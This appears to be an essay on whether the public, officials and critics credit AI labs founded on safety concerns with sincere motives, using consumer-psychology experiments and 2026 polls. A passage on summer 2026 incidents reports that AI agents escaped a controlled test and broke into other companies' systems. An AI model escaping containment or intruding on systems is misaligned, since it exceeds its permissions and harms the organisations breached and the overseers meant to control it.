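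Safety-founded AI labs have a further difficulty, which is that their founders are building the thing they fear. People who object to solvents, by comparison, can make paint without them. An observer can treat the founding of such a lab as evidence of concern only by accepting another argument, such as that someone will build powerful AI anyway and careful people should be among those who do. Anyone who rejects that argument may see a mismatch between the lab's words and deeds from the day it opens.

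### Stories about why a company began

Cinelli and LeBoeuf (2019), in *Keeping It Real*, tested whether a founder's motive changes what people think of a product. The Society for Consumer Psychology describes some of their experiments in *Is your favorite brand authentic?* (2019). Participants read about a granola brand called Sweet Things. Half read that a woman named Kelly, whose friends knew her for her homemade granola, had decided to make a living from it. The others read that a larger maker of gourmet snacks had created the brand to expand its market. Those who read about Kelly thought the brand was more authentic, and in a follow-up experiment they also expected the granola to be better.

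The two granola stories differ in the size of the company as well as the motive, and Bhattacharya and Sen found that people credit small firms with better motives. A test with cigarettes avoided this problem by having a nightclub manager start the business in both versions. In one, he rolled his own tobacco blends as a hobby, and in the other, he noticed blended cigarettes becoming popular. Participants rated the hobbyist's brand as more authentic and higher in quality, even though people generally dislike cigarettes.

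A love of granola or tobacco isn't a moral purpose, though. A researcher who started an AI lab because AI fascinated her would do well by this standard even if she never thought about safety. Hamby, Brinberg and Daniloski (2019), in *It's About Our Values*, came closer to the question about AI labs by comparing stories in which the founder wanted to improve other people's lives with stories in which the founder wanted status and success. Across three studies, readers thought a brand more authentic if its founder cared about others, because they believed such a founder had acted for good reasons.

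Two other results from Hamby and colleagues matter for AI labs. Readers' own values affected how good they thought a founder's reasons were. The researchers had predicted that people who put others' welfare first would respond most to a founder who did the same. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may likewise see no good reason to start a company because of them. They also found that believing in the founder's reasons did less to make a brand seem authentic after the company had merged. They had expected this, because customers may doubt that a founder's values survive a change of owner.

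Authenticity also depends on age, at least as marketing researchers measure it. Morhart, Malär and colleagues (2015) developed a widely used 15-item scale with four dimensions: credibility, integrity, symbolism and continuity. The continuity items cover a brand's history and its ability to survive trends, not its faithfulness to its origins. Guèvremont, who helped develop the scale, calls this dimension longevity in the doctoral thesis *Brand Authenticity* (2015), and also reports that authenticity seemed to protect brands from the consequences of a scandal. A lab that is a few years old could score well on integrity but badly on continuity, however closely it had kept to its founders' intentions.

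Most comparisons between good and bad founding stories lack a neutral group, so they can't show whether the good story helps or the bad one hurts. Kokkoris and Kamleitner (2026), in *Is authenticity rewarded or inauthenticity penalized?*, added a neutral group in three experiments with a total of 1,617 people. On measures such as willingness to buy and to recommend the brand, participants responded better to authentic brands than to inauthentic ones, but no better to authentic brands than to neutrally presented ones. If this holds for AI labs, a safety-founded lab would have an advantage over a lab that seems inauthentic, but not over one whose origins people know nothing about.

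The closest comparison between a founding purpose and a later conversion comes from research on luxury products. *Born to Be Sustainable* (Sani-Elia, Perez and Grinstein, 2023) compared products that a brand had designed from scratch to be sustainable ("born") with existing products that it had redesigned ("reborn"). In three experiments, people preferred the born products because they thought the brand more sincere. The effect was weaker for ordinary products. A redesign also implies that the old version was harmful, so the preference may reflect blame as well as timing, as in the experiments on reactive CSR. The study also compared products rather than companies, and a fashion house that has long ignored the environment could still launch a "born" sustainable handbag.

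No published experiment seems to have compared a company founded for a social purpose with an otherwise identical company that adopted the same purpose later. Cinelli and LeBoeuf varied why founders started a company, as did Hamby and colleagues, while Sani-Elia and colleagues varied when a product became sustainable. The prediction that people will trust safety-founded labs more than labs that adopted safety later is therefore inferred from separate experiments rather than from a direct test.

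### Non-profits and companies that profit from a mission

People also infer something about a company's purpose from its legal form. Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010) tested how much in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*. In their first experiment, Stanford participants read about a laptop bag from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser. The two versions differed only in whether the web address at the top of the page ended in ".org" or ".com". In a supplementary study, the researchers explicitly described Mozilla as either a non-profit or a for-profit organisation. Later experiments used World of Good, an online shop for ethical products, and gDitty, a device that tracks physical activity. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

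| Organisation | Participants | Warmth, non-profit | Warmth, for-profit | Competence, non-profit | Competence, for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (web address) | 127 | 4.22 | 3.64 | 5.29 | 5.64 |
| Mozilla (stated outright) | 123 | 4.75 | 4.31 | 5.27 | 5.63 |
| World of Good | 125 | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 5.29 |
| gDitty | 154 | 4.68 | 4.24 | 3.91 | 5.03 |

Participants rated the non-profit version warmer every time, by about half a point, and less competent. The competence ratings for World of Good and gDitty come from participants who saw nothing designed to make the organisation look more capable. Warmth was the average of "warm", "kind" and "generous". Aaker and colleagues didn't include sincerity, so the link between warmth and sincerity is only likely.

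People were less willing to buy from the non-profit because they doubted its competence. Two experiments showed that a hint of competence could remove this reluctance. Some participants saw an unrelated advertisement for magazines about money before they read about gDitty, and they were about equally willing to buy from either version. For World of Good, the hint was an endorsement from the *Wall Street Journal*, a highly credible source. It closed the gap in perceived competence, and participants then preferred to buy from the non-profit (4.75 compared with 3.92). The preference remained among the roughly half of participants who answered questions again a month later. Like the endorsed shop, an AI lab whose products obviously work may lose nothing by seeming warm.

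Few companies founded for a purpose are non-profits, however. Many are for-profit social ventures, which have a social mission but also make money for their owners. *To Profit or Not to Profit?* (Lee, Bolton and Winterich, 2017) reports seven studies in which people supported such ventures less than either non-profits or ordinary companies.

The Conversation's *A big hurdle do-good companies face* describes two of the studies. In one, people asked to give money to an organisation that supported literacy and education gave 40% less if they read that it was a for-profit social venture than if they read that it was a non-profit. In the other, people received money to buy a decorative notepad from either a non-profit or a for-profit social venture, and nearly two in three chose the non-profit. Most people switched to the social venture when they learned that the non-profit was known for excessive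 spending.

Lee and colleagues attribute these results to perceived greed. When a company emphasises a social mission, people expect all its money to go to that mission, so any profit looks like money taken from the cause. They don't expect this of an ordinary company. People judged the man in Newman and Cain's experiment who volunteered to win a woman's affection in a similar way. People accept that a grocer supports a food bank partly to win customers, but they seem less willing to accept mixed motives from a company that presents the cause as its reason for existing.

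The donation study is weak evidence about belief, because a sensible donor might prefer a non-profit without suspecting anyone of greed, simply because a charity can't legally pay out donations as dividends. The finding that ordinary companies also did better is harder to explain this way. Lee and colleagues suggest that a social venture can reduce suspicion by not overemphasising its mission, stating how much of its income goes to the cause, and showing that its profits are low, since people tend to overestimate profits. An AI lab can state how much it spends on safety research, but it would struggle to play down a mission that its founders gave as their reason for starting it.

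Research on corporate social entrepreneurship (CSE) suggests that people can credit a company with good motives even when only part of it has a social purpose. In CSE projects, an established company tries to earn money and solve a social problem at once, often through a new organisation. For example, the French food company Danone and the Grameen Group started Grameen Danone in Bangladesh in 2006 to sell cheap, enriched yoghurt to families with malnourished children. Eisterlehner (2016) surveyed 156 people for a master's project, *Exploring the differences of CSR and CSE activities on consumer attributions*. Participants attributed values-driven motives both to projects like this and to conventional corporate social responsibility (CSR), and these beliefs were associated with greater trust in the company.

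### How the labs began

OpenAI began as a non-profit. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* (December 2015) that it would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first.

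OpenAI then changed its legal form twice. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors, and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It said it needed billions of dollars for computing. In October 2025 it removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public benefit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

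Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. When it raised $124 million that May, Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company and said it would use the money to build more reliable AI systems. Reliability is both a safety goal and something business customers pay for, so observers can't tell from the word alone which motive came first. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced models. Observers must accept some version of this argument to see the founding as sincere.

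Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the following month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. A lab that sells nothing in the meantime gives up revenue for its stated purpose, but it also leaves outsiders with very little conduct to compare with its words.

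Anthropic's founders and Sutskever had all worked at OpenAI, so observers can easily take the founding of each new lab as a criticism of OpenAI. This may earn the new lab extra credit, but Jordan and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would also judge it more harshly if it turned out to be careless.

DeepMind is a less clear case. Its founders set out in London in 2010 to build general AI, and at least one of them, Shane Legg, had already written about its dangers. When Google bought the company in 2014, *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never published a list of the board's members. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had refused DeepMind's requests for a more independent legal structure. Readers in Hamby and colleagues' experiments gave a founder's values less weight after a change like DeepMind's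 sale.

Meta, by contrast, adopted a safety framework as an established company. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it and 15 other companies promised that before the next summit, in Paris, they would publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and committed in it to stop developing a model if the company found a critical risk that it couldn't reduce.

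Meta was not answering for an accident with an advanced model, so it doesn't resemble Corran. But it was meeting a deadline set by a promise to governments, and observers could reasonably call its motive stakeholder-driven. Anthropic had published its equivalent policy in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, long before Seoul. They weren't acting entirely unprompted, though, because all three companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. The labs founded on safety published their policies 14 to 17 months before Meta, but an observer could not learn much about why from the dates alone.

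### Legal form as a costly signal

An act is a costly signal of sincerity if insincere companies would lose too much by imitating it. Most founders can easily write a mission statement, so having one is weak evidence of sincerity. A legal structure that limits what founders and investors can earn or control might be stronger evidence, depending on how tightly it binds them.

The law binds public benefit corporations only loosely. In Delaware, where many American companies register, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2% of the shares, can sue directors for failing to do so. Shareholders can also drop the status by majority vote. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had registered as a benefit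 corporation in Nevada and had given up the status by May 2024.

Anthropic added a further restriction in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain the right to elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. This is a bigger concession for investors, who usually want control in exchange for their money. But a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

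The strictest form is a non-profit, which has no shareholders and can't pay out its profits. The invented numbers below show how an observer who starts at 50% might reason about each form.

| Legal form at founding | Sincere founders who would choose it | Insincere founders who would choose it | Ratio | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 56% |
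| The same, with outsiders electing most directors | 30% | 6% | 5 | 83% |
| Non-profit | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |

Now suppose the non-profit turns part of itself into a for-profit company. Many sincere founders might do this too, because advanced AI models cost billions of dollars to build. If 60% of sincere founders and 90% of insincere ones would do it, the observer's belief that the founders are sincere falls only from 91% to 87%. She still trusts them much more than if they had started a public benefit corporation. Real observers may be less forgiving, because research on hypocrisy suggests that people who feel they gave credit for a false signal react to more than the change in the evidence.

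The calculation is also about founders, who can leave while the legal form remains. OpenAI's non-profit form in 2015 was evidence about the people who chose it, several of whom have since left. To judge the present managers, an observer should give more weight to the choices those managers have made, including which restrictions they have kept against investors' wishes.

People can reason this way only if they know a lab's legal form, and many don't. Even participants who saw the ".org" address agreed more that Mozilla was a for-profit organisation (an average of 4.95 out of 7) than that it was a non-profit (2.94). Lee and her co-authors point out that people who put old clothes in a donation box often assume it belongs to a charity, when it may belong to a company. People who assume that a lab with a mission is a charity may feel deceived when they learn that it has shareholders, even if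 the lab never hid them.

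## How the American public has rated AI companies

Only people who have heard of a lab can know why its founders started it. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) report in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* that 47% of registered voters in the United States had heard of Anthropic and 74% had heard of OpenAI. Working with the polling company YouGov, they showed 2,187 voters a list of companies between 13 and 20 March 2026 and asked which ones they had heard of. At least 92% recognised each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, an invented company on the list, so few people were guessing.

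*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, found that most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart. Between 23 March and 3 April, 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud, including whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies or products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Those who had opinions talked mainly about ethical conduct, privacy, surveillance and whether a company put profit before the public.

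Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Of these, 51% had heard of Claude and 90% of ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the previous 30 days and 45% had used ChatGPT. None of these pollsters asked what people knew about the labs' origins, but the share who know why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI must be smaller than the share who recognise Anthropic's name.

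### How Anthropic can rank 15th and still be unpopular

Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. Separately, the polling company co/efficient contacted 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline between 2 and 4 May. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that these voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. Asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%.

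The two polls differ most in who rated the companies. The Harris Poll (2026) first asked 6,226 people in December 2025 to name the companies with the best and worst reputations, and used their answers to pick the 100 most visible. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, it surveyed another 18,523 people, each of whom rated two companies that they were "very" or "somewhat" familiar with, so nobody who was unfamiliar with Anthropic affected its rank. About 325 people rated each company.

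An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose 30 of every 100 voters are familiar with Anthropic. Of those 30, 20 like it and 10 dislike it. The other 70 know only that it is an AI company, and 10 of them like it, 40 dislike it and 20 have no opinion. A pollster who surveys only the 30 finds that twice as many people like Anthropic as dislike it. A pollster who surveys all 100 finds 30 in favour and 50 against, a net rating of −20.

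The ranking also combined six dimensions of reputation, so a company could do well for reasons that have little to do with safety. A high rank means only that a company did better than others on the list, and with 325 raters per company, chance could have affected the order considerably.

In March and April 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked adults whether they trusted various AI brands to do the right thing, and let them say they had no opinion. The table gives figures from *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out people with no opinion.

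| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Among all adults, trust exceeds distrust by about the same margin for Anthropic (8 points) and OpenAI (9 points). Among people with an opinion, Anthropic is 7 points ahead. Anthropic also places above OpenAI in the Axios Harris ranking, but the 53-place gap there suggests a much larger lead. Google's and Microsoft's AI brands do better than either lab, although neither company was founded out of concern about AI. Anthropic is only just ahead of Perplexity, an AI search company with no comparable safety mission.

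Familiarity doesn't fully explain why co/efficient's respondents were so much harsher on the two labs than Morning Consult's. One pollster surveyed registered voters, the other surveyed all adults, and they asked different questions. The co/efficient poll also covered data centres and electricity costs, which may have affected respondents' views of AI companies.

Polls about the labs' chief executives show how much a question's format matters when people don't know whom they are judging. In the co/efficient poll, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a better net rating (−33) than OpenAI's Sam Altman (−51). But in a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 that summer, about 76% distrusted Amodei to act responsibly on AI, compared with about 70% for Altman, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

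TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists nine technology leaders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him and 65% distrusting him. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". People who have to rate an AI executive they don't know may well choose distrust. Amodei's lower score may therefore mean only that fewer young people had heard of him.

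### What people think AI companies want

Most pollsters ask about AI companies as a group. Morning Consult came closest to asking about perceived sincerity when it surveyed 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026. Only 13% agreed that American AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", while 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI's risks. People agreed with few statements of any kind, so the other 87% do not necessarily think the companies are insincere. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to find, had only 31% agreement.

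A week later, between 13 and 15 May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults. They asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes, according to CBS News' published results:

| Purpose | Yes |
|---|---|
| Replace human workers | 78% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

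At least 49% must have said yes to both power and science, since the two shares, 78% and 71%, add up to 149%. Many Americans therefore think AI companies have mixed motives. They may assume that AI companies want power, as the students in Yoon and colleagues' study assumed that a company wanted a better image, without concluding that power is all the companies want.

In June, Verasight asked more directly about motives. It told people that AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry and asked which view came closest to their own.

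| View of the companies' proposals | Share |
|---|---|
| Mainly designed to benefit the companies | 43% |
| Equally motivated by public interest and self-interest | 15% |
| Mainly designed to protect the public | 9% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

Nearly five times as many people thought the proposals were mainly selfish as thought they were mainly protective. The wording probably widened the gap, because the selfish option mentioned favouring established players and blocking competition. That is closer to an egoistic motive than to the ordinary wish for profit that people tend to accept. The question also covered all AI companies together, including any that people might have judged more kindly.

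The results of other polls on trust in the industry depend on what people were asked to trust it to do.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed people on whether they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% did, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. A company's poll about its own industry deserves some suspicion, but YouGov conducted the interviews and the result is unfavorable to Anthropic. The question was about authority rather than honesty, so someone could believe that a lab sincerely cares about safety and still want somebody else to make these decisions.

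Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and those businesses include insurers with chatbots as well as AI labs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers opinions of the leaders of AI companies. Reuters/Ipsos polled people on whether AI companies had done enough to prevent serious harm, which The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

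| Dates | Source and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November to 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, 51,993 people aged 16 or over | Trust AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% |
| 2026 | Gallup, adults | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" (31% in 2025) |
| 17 to 20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worry that they haven't |
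| 24 to 27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,202 adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% "a lot" or "some", 74% little or none |

Voters in swing districts had similar views. In a Cook Political Report poll of 37 such districts, twice as many viewed AI companies unfavourably as favourably, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. YouGov's daily question for 13 November (2026) was "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" Questions like these show how little trust a lab starts with, but not whether people make an exception for a particular lab.

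### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI instead. The dispute peaked at the end of February, while the Harris researchers were still collecting ratings.

Under the augmentation principle, a refusal that costs a company government business should be good evidence of its motives. Slingshot Strategies described Anthropic's dispute to its respondents, then asked what they thought about AI being used in war. It reports praise for Anthropic across party lines, with some people treating the blacklisting as proof that the company was right. A 27-year-old Democrat in Ohio said that "Anthropic should get a medal". Several people had already praised Anthropic's position on military use and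 surveillance unprompted, when Slingshot asked about six companies in general.

The praise is hard to interpret because everyone heard the same account, with no comparison group, and that account contrasted Anthropic with a rival that had taken the contract. The reaction shows that people can admire a costly refusal once they know about it. It doesn't show how many people already knew, or that they were thinking about the company's founding, since they might have admired the same refusal by a company that had never mentioned safety.

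Morning Consult's net trust scores for Anthropic and OpenAI changed little between April 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the dispute. Anthropic's rose by 1.4 points and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Gemini's rose by 6 points, though Google took no comparable stand on principle. Since 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, the dispute could have greatly impressed the people who followed it and still had little effect on the average.

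Trust in Anthropic's intentions may also not extend to its technical judgement. In a June Verasight poll, 30% of people said they would trust the government more to determine whether a model was safe, 14% said Anthropic, and 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to say. On disputes about AI safety in general, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 15% thought AI companies should.

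The dispute also set Anthropic against the Trump administration, which gave people a political reason to like or dislike the company. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point difference between the parties in 2024. The difference for Anthropic was still 1 point in 2026. In March, the share of people who had heard of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, compared with 10 points higher for OpenAI. Perhaps Anthropic avoided the loss of Democratic support that hurt OpenAI because Democrats approved of its defiance. These figures fit that explanation but don't establish it.

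### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that Anthropic and Meta also admitted their AI had intruded on other organisations' systems. In its first disclosure, at the end of July, Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

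The labs responded by restricting their own work, a reactive step regardless of what their founders had intended when they started the labs. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused higher-risk training for several weeks.

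The incidents could have hurt the safety-founded labs more than others if people saw them as broken promises, or less if the labs' moral capital protected them. Testing this would require asking the same question about each lab before and after the summer. Morning Consult's figures stop in April, and the CNBC ratings of executives come from a single summer survey, so neither can show a change.

Opinions of AI as a whole changed much less than the events might suggest. In late September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be due to chance. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports an improvement,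 from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% between 1 and 5 October. Anyone who attributes a change between two polls to a single event could easily be wrong.

### The September calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer of Grok, said they agreed. President Trump rejected the idea, citing competition with China. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm Public First conducted for POLITICO in the three days after the essay appeared, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another from later that week. Hendrix collected the exact wording of five polls, including one from January.

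The table gives the share of people who wanted slower development or thought AI was moving too fast. The POLITICO poll's party figures are based on how people voted in the 2024 presidential election.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 26 January | Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
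| 13 to 15 September | POLITICO/Public First, 2,064 adults | Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 to 18 September | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| 17 to 20 September | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good | 55% | not given | not given |
| 24 to 27 September | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | not given | not given |
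| 24 to 28 September | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| 2 to 5 October | The Economist/YouGov, 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Wording probably accounts for much of the range. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to slow down, because its first two options applied only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News's question gave no reason, and the share who wanted to stop or slow down was 22 points lower.

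The rise from 59% in January to 71% in October may be partly real, since both polls asked registered voters whether AI was moving or advancing too quickly. Most of the increase was among Democrats, whose share rose by 18 points, compared with 5 points for Republicans. This suggests politics affected how people responded to the year's news, although the pollsters were different. Some concerns cross party lines. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

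No pollster seems to have asked why people thought the companies wanted to slow down. Reuters/Ipsos came close, finding that 69% had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown, and that 55% thought one would be good while 13% thought it would be bad. But people can agree with a proposal without trusting the motives of whoever makes it. Someone who thinks Amodei wants to hold back his competitors might still be glad if they slowed down. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, so at least 51% held both views.

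Answers to the Verasight question about regulation suggest that many people would suspect a commercial motive, but the question predates the September calls. People could also see a slowdown differently from regulation, because a company that slows down alone gives up sales. They would have more reason to credit a lab that slowed down first than one that asked everyone to slow down together.

### Founding, party and product

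Americans don't appear to give AI labs extra credit for being founded on a concern with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both were, yet they are 53 places apart in the Axios Harris ranking, and Google and Microsoft do better than either of them in both the co/efficient and Morning Consult polls. OpenAI may once have had an advantage that it lost when its legal form changed, but the surveys don't go back far enough to check. The ratings are better explained by how familiar and useful a company's products are, although Meta is just as familiar as Google and people trust it less.

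Anthropic's good rank among people who know it may also reflect who those people are. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than those with a high-school education or less, and men were about 12 points more likely than women. More educated people and men also trust AI brands more in general. Morning Consult's average net trust score across ten AI brands was 17.9 among college graduates and 8.3 among other adults, and it was 15.6 among men and 8.7 among women. Democrats, however, were more likely to know Anthropic but trusted AI brands less (10.9, compared with 18.8 for Republicans). The Harris researchers weighted each company's raters to match the population on key demographics, which should reduce such differences, but weighting can't remove other differences between people who have chosen to learn about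 Anthropic and people who haven't.

Product use could have a similar effect. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did. People familiar with Anthropic are more likely to use Claude, and may rate the company highly because the product works. They may also choose Claude because they already trust Anthropic.

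People also distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to their origins. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that political action committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections by October. It also describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about 85% of whom were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the elections. One of the survey's sponsors campaigns for strict regulation of AI, so the figure calls for some caution. Even so, a lab that promises safety could face the same charge of hypocrisy as Caterpillar if its political spending seems to contradict its mission.

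When Slingshot asked whether people trusted Musk to manage the risks of AI, several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about.

Pollsters could separate the effect of a founding story from these other influences with a method Verasight used in the same June survey. Verasight asked about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It told a random half of respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the others only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference close to what chance could produce. None of the published polls described here compared responses to a safety claim with and without the story of the lab's founding.

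## How officials, critics and safety specialists read the labs' motives

Most people surveyed know little about any particular lab. Officials, rival researchers and AI safety specialists know much more, but they also disagree about the labs' motives.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend an industry's rules to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had just shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025,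 *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) described the alleged strategy: Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which drives out startups and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use. This is a strategic-driven attribution that comes close to an egoistic one, because Sacks thinks Anthropic is exploiting people's fear rather than just making money while it does something useful.

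Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side. Clark's essay explains why the company warns about AI, which its agreement with the administration does not. His explanation is values-driven, since he says he warns people because he is afraid.

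The rules a lab supports are better evidence of its motives than its warnings, which a frightened lab and a scheming one would both issue. Anthropic (2026) claims that safety policies like its own helped to inform rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A critic could reply that Anthropic was helping to make its existing practice compulsory. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have adopted similar policies, so Anthropic is hardly the only company that can follow these rules. The criticism could still apply to stricter rules that Anthropic might support later.

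Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same charge two years before Sacks. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that a few companies would control AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder. In an interview published in January by CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, he said that regulating research creates "regulatory capture by big tech".

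LeCun also makes a strategic-driven attribution, but he applies it to big companies that warn about AI, whatever their founders intended. The Decoder reports that he has also accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty and moral corruption for pursuing general AI while warning of its dangers. He couldn't have made this charge of hypocrisy against a company that had never warned of those dangers.

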